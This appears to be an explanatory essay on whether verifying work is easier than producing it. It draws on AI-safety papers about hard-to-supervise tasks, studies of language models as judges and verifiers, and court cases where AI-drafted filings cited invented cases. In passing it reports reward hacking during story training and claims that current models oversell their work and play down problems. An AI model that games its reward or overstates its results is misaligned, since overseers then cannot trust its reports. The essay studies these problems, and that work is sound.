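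Work is classed by how people can check it, not by the kind of thinking that went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions, so Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research. The class also depends on when people can check the work. A forecast about 2060 has a right answer, but nobody who has to act on it today can look it up. Work can also change class. Several proposals for supervising AI began as pure argument and became testable once models were good enough to try them on.

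If a question has a right answer, lasting disagreement shows that many people are wrong. But it doesn't show that checking an answer is as hard as producing one, because finding the right answer is hard too. Carlsmith also notes that philosophers often agree about which work is of top quality while disagreeing about the conclusions. An editor might recognize an excellent paper on free will without knowing whether anyone has free will. Recognizing good work is enough for deciding whom to hire, but not for deciding whether to abolish prisons on the grounds that nobody is responsible for their crimes.

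When people can't judge a piece of work directly, they can look at how it was produced. Carlsmith's example is a string theory textbook, which someone could evaluate by reading it or by considering the professors who wrote it. Most real evaluation does some of both. Researchers often have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do good work, but they may have less such evidence about an AI model. They might therefore need to check the same paper more closely if an AI wrote it.

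### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides tasks differently. It starts from Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Many tasks fall in between.

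The paper then separates fuzzy tasks that people judge well from those they judge badly. It would be hard to write down rules for recognizing a bus in a photograph, but almost anyone can see whether there is one. So the lack of a written standard doesn't by itself make checking unreliable. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the term "hard-to-supervise" for fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

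The word "systematically" matters because extra reviewers can correct random mistakes. If nine reviewers are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. But if all nine learned the same false theory, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and adding a tenth reviewer with the same training won't help.

People judge hard-to-supervise tasks badly by definition, so the question is which tasks are hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues count writing as easy to supervise because people can give AI models reliable feedback on it. That seems right for writing a clear email but less so for fiction, where Motwani and colleagues cite only moderate agreement among expert judges. A single piece of work can also require both easy and hard judgments. Most readers can tell whether an essay on the First World War is clear, but far fewer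 can tell whether it gets the war's causes right.

Choosing which research to do is probably hard to supervise. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals written by an AI model, with four researchers scoring each. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, other researchers had the same preference only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

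After discussion, the researchers' overall agreement with those outside their pair was 49%, no higher than before. But when a researcher reported strong confidence, which happened in only about a fifth of the comparisons, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. The researchers may therefore have had some sense of when their judgments were reliable, which would help a checker who can decline to give a verdict. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to good research, though, so we don't know whether the confident judgments were correct.

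The result also complicates Carlsmith's classes. The proposals were for experiments whose results other scientists could check in the usual ways. But the researchers had to choose between the proposals before any results existed, so they could only think and argue about which was better.

### Proxies and correlated evidence

Bowkis and colleagues give two main examples of hard-to-supervise tasks. Both come from assessing whether an advanced AI system is safe, but similar problems arise elsewhere.

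One fuzzy task is judging what a proxy shows. A proxy is something people measure because they can't safely or easily measure what they care about. Researchers can't give a powerful AI system the chance to cause a disaster to see whether it would, so they might test whether it answers questions honestly instead. Scoring the answers may be crisp, but judging what the score implies about the system's behavior in more dangerous situations is fuzzy. Similarly, an inspector can easily compare two schools' test scores but may find it hard to say which school prepares children better for adult life.

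The other example is combining pieces of evidence that aren't independent. Suppose you start out thinking that a system is as likely to be dangerous as safe. Ten studies then each give a reassuring result, which is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is dangerous. If the studies are independent, each one doubles the odds that the system is safe:

odds of safe to dangerous = 2^10 = 1,024 to 1

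If the ten studies are independent, the chance of danger is about 0.1%. But if their results all depend entirely on the same theory of how AI models behave, they provide only as much evidence as one study. The odds of safety are then 2 to 1, and the chance of danger is 33%. A reviewer could check every study, find no mistakes, and still underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 300. A minister who reads ten studies of rent caps could make the same mistake if they all used data from one city.

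Looking for connections between pairs of studies may not be enough. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of results can be dependent even if every pair of them is independent. For example, if you flip two fair coins, knowing how one of them landed doesn't help you predict whether they match, but you can tell once you know how both landed.

### When people can learn from failure

Science has made progress even though scientists have often judged ideas badly. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether. They gave up the idea after an experiment by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues think this kind of correction works well when hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well in fields such as psychology, where testing is harder.

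People also have to survive their mistakes to learn from them. If researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe, its developer might release it before anyone finds the error. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients is the most direct way to find out whether it works, but it could kill them. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not show what it does in a person.

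Some tasks allow safer feedback that is still fairly direct. Griffin's example is training an AI to make money, first with a virtual trading account and then with a real one. Even a fuzzy task, such as writing a document about a company's culture, may eventually affect something measurable, such as profit. But profit depends on many other things, so one company's results would be weak evidence about the document.

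One of Carlsmith's readers objected to his classes along these lines. As Carlsmith restated the objection, people can evaluate almost everything except alignment and bridge-building by waiting for it to fail. He had already pointed out in the essay that waiting can take a long time and produce few results to learn from. A pension reform, for example, could take forty years to fail, and a country might try only two or three in that time.

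### Expensive checks and impossible ones

People call tasks "hard to verify" for different reasons. *Benchmarking real work* distinguishes tasks with unclear goals from tasks with clear goals where success is hard to confirm. In the second case, the only obstacle may be the time and money that checking requires. *LLM verification* similarly contrasts cases where human judgment is the standard, which take little time and money to check, with cases where the answer depends on facts about the world, which take a lot. A publisher can ask readers whether they enjoy a story, but a company may need a trial with thousands of patients to learn whether its drug prevents strokes.

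Expensive checks are still useful because people don't have to run them on everything. A foundation that funds 1,000 laboratory studies could pay other scientists to repeat 20 of them, then see how often its ordinary reviewers had approved a study that didn't replicate. It can't do this if the only decisive test is too dangerous to run. It also can't do this for a dispute about how much the young owe the old, because no test would give a result to compare with the reviewers' opinions.

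Some tasks may also look harder to check than they are because nobody has yet done them well enough. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes asking 12 AI models from a three-year period to reproduce the same piece of research. The earliest models' attempts were so far from right that they contained nothing a test could have scored. Someone who had seen only those attempts might have concluded that the task was impossible to verify.

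### Four questions that separate the views

The three views make different predictions about four questions. Some of their defenders didn't answer these questions directly, so some of the predictions below are inferences from their arguments.

| Question | Checking is easier almost everywhere | Checking has no general advantage | It depends on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone who could not produce good work recognize it? | Usually | Often not, because they don't know which faults to look for | Yes if they can see results or follow a proof, but much less in conceptual work |
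| Do qualified checkers agree, and are they right, without an answer key? | They agree well above chance and are mostly right | They may agree because they miss the same faults | Yes on tasks like spotting a bus, but not on hard-to-supervise tasks |
| Do partial checkers cover what remains? | Largely, especially if an assistant points out faults | No, because they find only the faults someone thought to test for | Only if the work divides into parts that people can judge |
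| Does the advantage survive a producer who adapts to the checker? | Often, if the checker has enough help | No, because the faults that remain are the ones the checker misses | More often where experiments or proofs limit what the producer can get away with |

On the first two questions, the third view predicts that the same people will do well on some tasks and badly on others, so a single success or failure is weak evidence for or against it. A better test would compare tasks that differ in how much feedback people get, and measure whether checkers are right as well as whether they agree.

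A partial checker, such as a list of criteria or a search for contradictions, is a test that detects some faults but can't certify that the work is good. Bowkis and colleagues think dividing a task into parts helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. But some parts, such as deciding how relevant an experiment is to the conclusion, may still be fuzzy. Someone also has to combine the verdicts, which is difficult when the evidence is correlated.

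The last question matters most when developers train AI models to win people's approval. Bowkis and colleagues expect the remaining mistakes to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. They also expect AI models to make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, a model building a secret test of another model might give the test file a name that reveals its purpose. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, AI models already oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on larger or harder tasks. Carlsmith thinks experiments and formal proofs leave a dishonest producer less room to mislead people than verbal arguments do. If he is right, an AI that adapts to its checkers should gain more undeserved approval in philosophy than in physics.

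## Measuring the same AI model as producer and as checker

An AI model can write and judge the same work under the same conditions thousands of times, which people rarely do. This makes models convenient for testing whether recognizing good work is easier than producing it. Most of the experiments use mathematics or quiz questions with known answers, but Motwani and colleagues used short stories, which have no answer key.

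### Choosing among its own stories

Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with about 4 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each wrote several stories from the same prompt, compared every pair, and picked the story that won the most comparisons. GPT-5.2, a much larger model from OpenAI, then compared the pick with five other stories for that prompt. Random picks would have won about half of these comparisons. Both models' picks won more than half, even when chosen from only two stories. Their win rates rose with the number of stories they chose from, and the larger model always gained more.

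Any judge with some skill should gain from extra drafts, because the best story in a larger batch tends to be better. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of two stories is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of eight is 1.42 above it. The larger model may have gained more because it judged better, because its stories varied more in quality, or both.

The experiment shows that a model can pick a story better than its average one. The model wrote every candidate, so the experiment did not test whether it could recognize a story better than any it could write.

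### Training on the model's own verdicts

Motwani and colleagues then tried to train the smaller model to write better stories. In one version, a judge model scored each story against a fixed rubric of criteria for good work. The score rose almost to its maximum, but the stories stopped improving within a few hundred training steps, when their win rate against the original model's stories leveled off at around 55–65%. The trained model also repeated phrases more than the original did, and some of its stories contained stray symbols. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better.

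The same thing happened when the researchers trained models on one criterion, such as plot coherence. The stories kept improving on that criterion for all 200 steps, but their overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then fell.

The researchers therefore changed the rubric during training. They started with one criterion, whether the story follows the prompt, and added another every 100 steps until there were 13. The newest criterion counted for half of the reward, and the earlier ones shared the other half. A frozen copy of the original model compared the stories in pairs, one criterion at a time, and each story's reward depended on how many comparisons it won.

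Judging one criterion at a time gives the writer much clearer feedback. If a judge weighs 13 criteria equally and gives one overall verdict, a difference in dialogue has only 1/13 as much influence on that verdict as it would on a verdict about dialogue alone. The information a verdict gives about dialogue falls with the square of that influence, so for evenly matched stories it is 1/169 as much.

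With the changing rubric, the model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. The three professional annotators, who didn't know which model had written which story, preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The trained model also won 40% of its contests against the untrained 8B model, up from 12% before training.

The changing rubric deserves only part of the credit. GPT-5.2 also judged versions of the method with one or both changes removed:

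| Win rate against the original model | Judge scores each story alone | Judge compares pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 57.5% | 69.6% |
| Changing rubric | 55.7% | 73.9% |

For stories, most of the improvement came from comparing pairs, and changing the rubric helped only when the judge compared pairs. For answers to health questions, changing the rubric mattered more. Without comparisons, it improved scores by 13.4%, compared with 8.3% for the fixed rubric and 14.6% for the full method. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, are easier than story criteria to score without a second answer for comparison.

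People contributed to these results too, because the researchers supplied the criteria. The small model didn't have to work out for itself what makes a story good.

### A model in place of the right answer

The selection test used GPT-5.2 in place of an answer key, so it shows only that the small models' choices agreed with that larger model's preferences more often than chance.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how far such preferences can differ from people's. It uses 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit writing forum and counts the one with clearly more upvotes as better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model tested, picked the more popular story 73% of the time, while small open models did so only 56–60% of the time. GPT-5.2 is newer and may do better, and upvotes are an imperfect measure of quality.

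A taste that both models share, such as one for ornate prose, would make the small model look more skilled than it is. But mistakes by the larger model that are unrelated to the small model's mistakes would make the small model look less skilled. For example, if the small model's picks are really better 70% of the time and the larger model judges 73% of pairs correctly, the measured win rate will be only 59% (0.70 × 0.73 + 0.30 × 0.27).

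In direct comparisons, other judges also favored the trained model's stories over the original's, but by different margins. On a separate set of writing prompts, GPT-5.2 chose the trained model's stories 69% of the time, DeepSeek V3.2 65%, and Claude Opus 4.5 59%. When Claude scored stories one at a time, it rated the trained model's slightly lower than the original's.

The human study best addresses this problem because it doesn't rely on GPT-5.2. The annotators judged the trained model's stories, not its earlier selections, so they tested the small model's judgment only indirectly. Still, if that judgment were unrelated to human taste, training on it would probably not have produced stories that people preferred.

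A judge that does well on one set of stories can do much worse on another. Fein and colleagues trained their own judges, which reached 78% accuracy on the Reddit pairs. One of these judges then picked the best and worst of 64 new AI-written stories for each of 40 prompts. People preferred its "best" story to its "worst" 56% of the time.

### Judges that don't know the answer

For many questions, a judge has to know whether an answer is true as well as whether it reads well. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions and answers. One question is what expense to record in 2023 for a two-year phone lease that began in April. The lease costs $21,000 in total, with $3,000 paid at the start. The right answer is $7,875, nine months' share of the total. A judge who didn't know to spread the cost over the lease could easily accept $3,000.

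Experts graded six AI models' responses to these questions and to 40 mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues then tested the models as LLM judges (large language models that score or compare work), giving each judge one right and one wrong response to the same question. GPT-4o's agreement with the experts, corrected for chance (kappa), was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly itself, but only 0.30 on questions it had got wrong.

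Those questions may have been harder to judge, but the main problem was probably missing knowledge, because GPT-4o's kappa on them rose to 0.83 when it was given an expert's answer. When it was given its own wrong answer instead, kappa fell to 0.16. A much smaller model with the expert's answer could judge better than GPT-4o without it.

A kappa of 0.30 still means that GPT-4o sometimes recognized an answer it couldn't produce, but not reliably enough to replace an expert. The expert answers also have to be right. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for an existing benchmark and found that 15 were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

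*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the AI conference ICLR, reports that models were often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same tasks, which included multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. They accepted right answers more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and they missed small errors in solutions that were otherwise correct. Giving them explicit criteria helped.

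A checker like that would be most useful for sorting good work from obviously bad work, and much less useful to a lawyer looking for the one wrong date in a good contract.

### What makes errors hard to catch

Answer keys let researchers measure what makes checking easier or harder, though they can't show whether a model recognizes a good essay. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then check one another's solutions. Checkers accepted more of the right answers when the problems were easier, and they rejected fewer of the wrong answers when a stronger model had written them.

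This is probably because a strong model makes fewer obvious mistakes, so the ones that remain look more like good work. This matters for oversight because a checker that caught most of an older model's errors may catch a smaller share of a newer model's.

A checker's own problem-solving ability made little difference on easy problems, and on the hardest ones it helped only above a certain level. Zhou and colleagues found cases where GPT-4o had no advantage over a small model as a checker, because neither improved the results much.

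*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested checkers on olympiad mathematics, much of it open-ended proofs. Experts spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake or lacked enough justification.

Weak checkers passed nearly every step. To stop them from getting credit for this, Pandit and colleagues used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right steps a checker accepts and the share of wrong steps it rejects. A checker that passes everything gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin flip. GPT-5 reached 87% and Llama 3.3 70B 54%.

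The model gpt-oss-20B became considerably better at spotting errors when it reasoned for longer about each solution, but taking a majority vote among up to 16 of its quick verdicts made almost no difference. Pandit and colleagues think longer reasoning helped more because a checker has to work through a proof in order. The weak effect of voting also fits the idea that copies of one model miss the same errors.

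Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models as producers and checkers. They measured the generation-verification gap as "verifier gain", the share of answers the checker accepts that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker from a different model family. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the producer's, the more wrong answers it accepted.

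Strong reasoning models gained very little from checking their own solutions, perhaps because they had already checked them while solving the problem. Lu and colleagues searched models' solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" and found them in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Similarly, a writer who revises every sentence as she goes may gain little from rereading her draft the same evening, though a colleague might still find mistakes.

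Checking also helped more with Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than with factual questions, where someone who doesn't know the answer usually can't confirm it by thinking harder.

### Recognizing facts and listing them

Davidson and colleagues found that models can recognize facts they can't recall. They trained eight open models on sentences stating 150 invented facts, one of which was that the drug Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models learned to confirm the facts before they could produce them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to produce the old ones sooner than the ability to confirm them.

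The advantage was largest when the models had only partly learned a fact. With enough training, most could both state and confirm it. Larger commercial models showed a similar pattern. They could often do both for recent stock index prices, which many websites report, but they never fully learned winning lottery numbers, which get much less coverage.

After Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a new answer to replace an old one, the models recalled the new answer but accepted both when asked to check them. A model updated after an election might therefore name the new finance minister correctly and still agree that the previous minister holds the post.

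Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers themselves, while Lu and colleagues used mistakes that models had made. This difference may explain why these results seem to conflict with the small gains that Lu and colleagues found on factual questions. A model that thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will give that answer and then approve it, but it will correctly say no if a researcher asks whether the capital is Perth.

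A different limit appears when a question has many acceptable answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave models a list of 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged the words one at a time or listed all the words that fit. Scores for both tasks ranged from 0 to 1, with penalties for including wrong words and for leaving out right ones. Judging scores rose from 0.60 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested to 0.77 for the largest, and listing scores rose from 0.26 to 0.48.

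The models understood the rules, because when they wrote each rule as a short program, the program picked almost exactly the right words. Reasoning before answering shrank the gap for GPT-5.1 from 0.26 to 0.01. Reasoning helped less reliably when no simple rule existed. For example, models wrote tests to decide whether programs met a description in ordinary language. Without reasoning, only 19–42% of correct programs passed these tests, because the tests required things that weren't in the description. Reasoning helped a Claude Opus model with this task but not GPT-5.1.

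Models were also poor at detecting omissions from a list. When Chen and colleagues planted errors, models detected wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can question an item on the page but has to search for a missing one, such as a precedent left out of a legal brief. So the advantage Chen and colleagues measured in checking single answers doesn't carry over to checking whether a set of answers is complete.

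### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing percentages that aren't on the same scale. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* compares models' accuracy at solving tasks with their accuracy at checking answers. Pandit and colleagues similarly compared the share of steps each model got right with the share it judged correctly when checking its own solutions. The second share was usually higher, so they concluded that checking tends to be easier.

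But a checker that passes every step will judge exactly as many steps correctly as the producer got right. A model therefore needs to catch only slightly more errors than it raises false alarms to look better at checking. On hard problems, even random verdicts can look good. Here are two invented examples:

| Producer's answers that are right | How the checker decides | Verdicts that are right | Passed answers that are right |
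|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | It flips a coin | 50% | 20% |
| 90% | It passes 85% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones | 85% | 98% |

The coin flip in the first row is useless as a checker, while the checker in the second row cuts the share of wrong answers from 10% to 2%. Verifier gain correctly reflects this difference, at 0 points for the coin flip and 8 for the other checker. Comparing the first and third columns is misleading because it makes checking look 30 points easier than producing in the first row and 5 points harder in the second.

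The mix of right and wrong answers also matters. Zhou and colleagues gave checkers equal numbers of each where they could, which tests skill fairly but doesn't reflect the mix found in practice. Chen and colleagues note the same difference between their two tasks. When acceptable answers are rare, a pass is much weaker evidence that an answer is good. This may help explain why sampling many candidates and judging each one didn't produce better sets than a single attempt in their experiments.

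The checkers in these studies also had different tasks. Motwani and colleagues asked which of two stories was better, while *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* asked whether an answer was correct. Krumdick and colleagues tested both tasks. On questions GPT-4o could answer itself, its agreement with the experts (kappa) was 0.78 when it chose between two responses and 0.46 when it graded one response alone. Krumdick and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly, because every pair contained one right and one wrong response, which often differed a lot in quality. But as with the two legal briefs, a checker can choose the better response without knowing whether it is good enough.

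## Law: checking citations, filings and decisions

Lawyers and judges can use public records to check whether a cited case exists, but no record settles how many years a bank robber should spend in prison. Many of the other claims they have to check fall between these two.

### Does the cited case exist?

Courts partly follow earlier decisions, so lawyers cite them to support their arguments. Anyone can find out in minutes whether a cited case exists. The nonprofit Free Law Project runs a free website for looking up citations, and developers can use its database of more than 18 million citations to check a whole brief at once (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

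Courts still receive filings that cite invented cases. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with material made up by AI. It had 2,334 cases by late November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks notes that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, which Charlotin attributes largely to better AI tools. He doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. But his database includes only inventions that a court noticed, so we can't tell from it how many went unnoticed.

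One of the most serious fake-citation cases of 2026 was a murder appeal in Georgia. Hannah Payne was serving life plus 13 years when she asked for a new trial. The prosecutor's opposing brief cited nonexistent cases, along with real cases that didn't support its arguments. According to the Georgia Supreme Court's opinion, *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (Land, 2026), the same prosecutor then largely prepared the trial court's order denying the request, and the fake cases ended up in that order.

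Georgia Supreme Court justices found nine faulty citations. Court TV's *Payne appeal sent back to trial court as justices sanction prosecutor* reports that the prosecutor then found 12 more errors, which she blamed on her use of AI. So even judges who knew something was wrong had found fewer than half of the errors. Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026) reports that the court suspended the prosecutor from practicing before it for six months and canceled the trial court's order.

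The trial judge could have looked up the cases before signing the order, but may have assumed that the prosecutor had already done so. Even an easy check won't catch errors if nobody does it because everyone assumes someone else has.

### Does the case support the point?

Bryan Garner, an authority on legal writing, says a brief full of invented cases is easy to catch. It is harder to notice that a real case doesn't support the point a lawyer cites it for.

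In January 2026, lawyers in a Delaware business dispute filed a brief that they had revised with AI. Five days later, opposing counsel reported that it contained fictitious citations and invented quotations. The lawyers filed a corrected version the next day, but the judge, Lori Will (2026), found in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that they had removed the quotation marks and kept the false descriptions of what the cases had decided. For example, the brief still cited a real case for a general principle about the financial interests of fiduciaries (people who must act on someone else's behalf). That case is about spending company money for personal benefit and doesn't contain the principle.

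Looking up that citation would have confirmed only that the case was real. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that such a case can also survive a quick skim, because it may come from a related area of law. Somebody has to read it carefully with the disputed point in mind. Langham (2026) describes a firm that responded to similar errors by requiring a PDF of the court's opinion for every quotation. This makes invented quotations easy to catch, but a lawyer still has to read the PDF to see whether the opinion supports the argument.

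Specialized research tools don't remove the need for this reading. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in tools that retrieve legal documents before answering.

Reading a case to check whether it supports a point is still less work than searching for one that does, but checking a brief with 40 citations would take 20 hours at half an hour each. A lawyer who found the cases by reading them has already done most of that work. When AI finds them, reading them becomes a separate job that a busy lawyer can skip.

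The fall in reported cases may partly reflect a shift toward errors that are harder to notice. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes a federal appeals court's observation in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes or false statements of law. Charlotin records these errors only if a judge catches them. Such a shift would fit the finding by Zhou and colleagues that checkers reject fewer of the wrong answers written by stronger models.

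A bad citation doesn't show that the conclusion is wrong, either. The Delaware judge had already ruled for the side that filed the faulty brief. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the Crown Prosecution Service recently cited a fictitious case to the High Court in England. The court called this unsatisfactory but decided that it made no difference to the outcome. Checking citations tests the support offered for a conclusion, but the conclusion may have other support.

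### A checklist for default judgments

Some legal decisions depend mostly on whether a file meets a list of requirements. If someone sues over an unpaid debt and the defendant never responds, the court can enter a default judgment for the plaintiff. Defendants respond to fewer than 9% of debt collection cases in California, so there is usually nobody to point out a mistake. Court staff have a few minutes per case to check about a dozen requirements.

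*AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues) audited 100 cases in which a California court had granted a default judgment to a company that buys old debts. In 37 cases, the plaintiff should have had to correct errors before judgment. In four others, the court should have reduced the amount, and in another four it should not have granted the judgment at all. Serious defects included filing a lawsuit after the legal deadline. In a second sample of 100 requests, six had defects this serious, but the court hadn't rejected any of the 100 on the grounds that the researchers checked.

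Law students decided which files were defective by answering narrow questions, which took an average of 14 minutes per case. They marked only 23 of 8,400 answers "unclear". Three students reviewed each case independently, and the researchers treated the majority's answer as correct.

The students agreed 99% of the time on whether a file contained proof that the defendant had agreed to the debt. But almost every file contained such proof, so they would have agreed about 97% of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.66.

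Worledge and colleagues then built an AI assistant and tested it on 66 other law students. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, spending up to ten minutes on each. All the students had the list of requirements, and half also saw the assistant's recommendation on each requirement, with supporting quotations from the file. On average, the assistant raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points and cut the time spent on each requirement by 26%.

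The table gives the annotators' kappa, the students' accuracy in the trial, and the accuracy a student would have achieved by passing every file without reading it. This last figure follows from the number of defects in the trial cases.

| Requirement | Kappa | Pass every file | Students without AI | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, and lawsuit filed in time | 0.56 | 84% | 78% | 88% |
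| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 0.57 | 92% | 86% | 94% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 0.64 | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement to the debt | 0.66 | over 99% | 95% | 98% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 0.68 | 96% | 87% | 92% |
| Debtor's address | 0.82 | 89% | 86% | 91% |
| Sworn declaration | none (every file passed) | 100% | 96% | 99% |

Students without the assistant did worse on all seven requirements than if they had passed every file, while students with it did better than that on three. But passing every file catches no defects, and students without the assistant caught 91% of those involving the last payment date or the filing deadline, though only 42% of the files they rejected on this ground were defective. Students with the assistant caught 97% of these defects, and 59% of the files they rejected on this ground were defective. A clerk may have to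 recheck a file after a false alarm, but a missed defect can cost someone part of their wages.

### Why the quotations helped

Splitting a case into requirements probably makes it easier to judge. "Should this company win?" becomes a set of narrower questions, such as whether the last payment came less than four years before the lawsuit, which a reviewer can answer by finding and comparing two dates. Combining the answers is just as easy, because a file that fails any requirement fails altogether, so nobody has to decide whether a strong record of ownership makes up for a missing address. Bowkis and colleagues worried about tasks where recombining the parts takes judgment, but this rule removes most of that difficulty here.

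The trial doesn't measure how much the splitting helped, because both groups had the same checklist. Students without the assistant rejected more defective cases than the court had, and Worledge and colleagues suggest that the checklist may have contributed. But the students also had ten minutes per case, while court staff may have as little as four.

The trial does show that recommendations with quotations helped. An average file has about 55 pages, and much of the work is finding the right page. The assistant first picked out relevant passages. Software then discarded any passage it couldn't find in the original file, so the assistant couldn't support a recommendation with an invented quotation. The student could go straight to the highlighted text and decide whether it met the requirement.

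The time savings fit this explanation. Students saved 33% of their time on the last payment date, which they otherwise had to search several pages to find. They saved only 7% on proof of agreement to the debt, which is in a narrower part of the file, and that difference could be due to chance. The students didn't seem to copy the assistant blindly. On the last payment date and filing deadline, the assistant alone was right 86% of the time, students alone 78%, and the two together 88%.

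Quotations helped less with the record of who had owned the debt, which takes more reasoning to check. Students caught five of the nine defects both with and without the assistant. Nine defects are too few for a firm conclusion, but it may be harder to point to a gap in a record than to a written date.

A file can also meet every requirement when the defendant has already paid. Passing the checklist shows that the company's papers are in order, but the checklist was never meant to replace the defendant's account.

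### Does AI drafting save lawyers time?

A brief can cite real cases accurately and still hurt the client. Hicks describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes needlessly conceded points or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. To catch such mistakes, a lawyer has to know the client and the case and work out what the brief should have argued, which is a large part of writing it.

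Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that checking cancels out much of what lawyers hope to gain from AI. The idea amounts to a subtraction:

net value = time saved − time spent checking

Lawyers have a duty not to mislead the court, so Yuvaraj expects that the more they use AI, the more they will have to check by hand, and that the net value of using it will often be negligible.

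In *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, published in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, a practitioner replied that checking is a lawyer's job. Lawyers already check memos by junior colleagues, expert reports and even briefs by partners. The practitioner considers editing a draft that is 60% good faster than writing from scratch, because lawyers can start at once. He or she also accuses many litigators of citing cases they have never read, argues that AI has exposed this existing problem, and criticizes Yuvaraj for offering no measurements of how lawyers spend their time.

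Another practitioner defended Yuvaraj in the comments, arguing that lawyers using ordinary research methods find real cases, while someone given an invented one could spend a long time confirming that it doesn't exist. Tools like the Free Law Project's have made that check much quicker. The commenter also pointed out that lawyers have to check for precedents the AI left out, which is a harder objection to answer.

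Both sides may be right about different kinds of work, because AI saves little time when most of a job is reading that a careful lawyer has to do anyway. Suppose a brief takes five hours of reading cases and eight hours of writing. If AI cuts the writing to two hours and the lawyer still reads every case, the total falls from 13 hours to seven. But a research memo that takes ten hours of reading and one hour of writing will still take at least ten. Neither side has timed lawyers doing these jobs, so nobody knows how much legal work resembles each.

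The comparison with junior colleagues is also weak because, as Carlsmith noted, people often have better evidence that a colleague is trying to do good work than they have for an AI model.

### Improving weak memos and worsening strong ones

A lawyer who edits an AI draft has to recognize which changes are improvements. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a randomized trial in which about 100 law students summarized legal sources, applied them to a client's problem in a memo, and then revised the memo. Students who used AI to summarize the sources did 50% to 70% better on that task than those who didn't, and finished sooner. They also did better at writing the memo, which everyone did without AI.

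In the last stage, all the students used AI to revise their memos. Weak memos often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse.

Students with weak memos could gain by accepting most of the AI's suggestions, but those with strong memos had to notice when a suggestion was worse than what they had written, and some apparently couldn't. If so, people who can write good legal analysis may not recognize it, at least when the alternative is fluent and confidently worded.

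Chance could explain part of the pattern. Marks for legal memos contain some noise, so some of the highest first marks were lucky. Even if the revision changed nothing, the memos with the highest first marks would tend to score lower the second time, and those with the lowest would tend to score higher. A group that revised without AI would have shown the size of this effect, but every student used AI at that stage.

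### Different judges, same file

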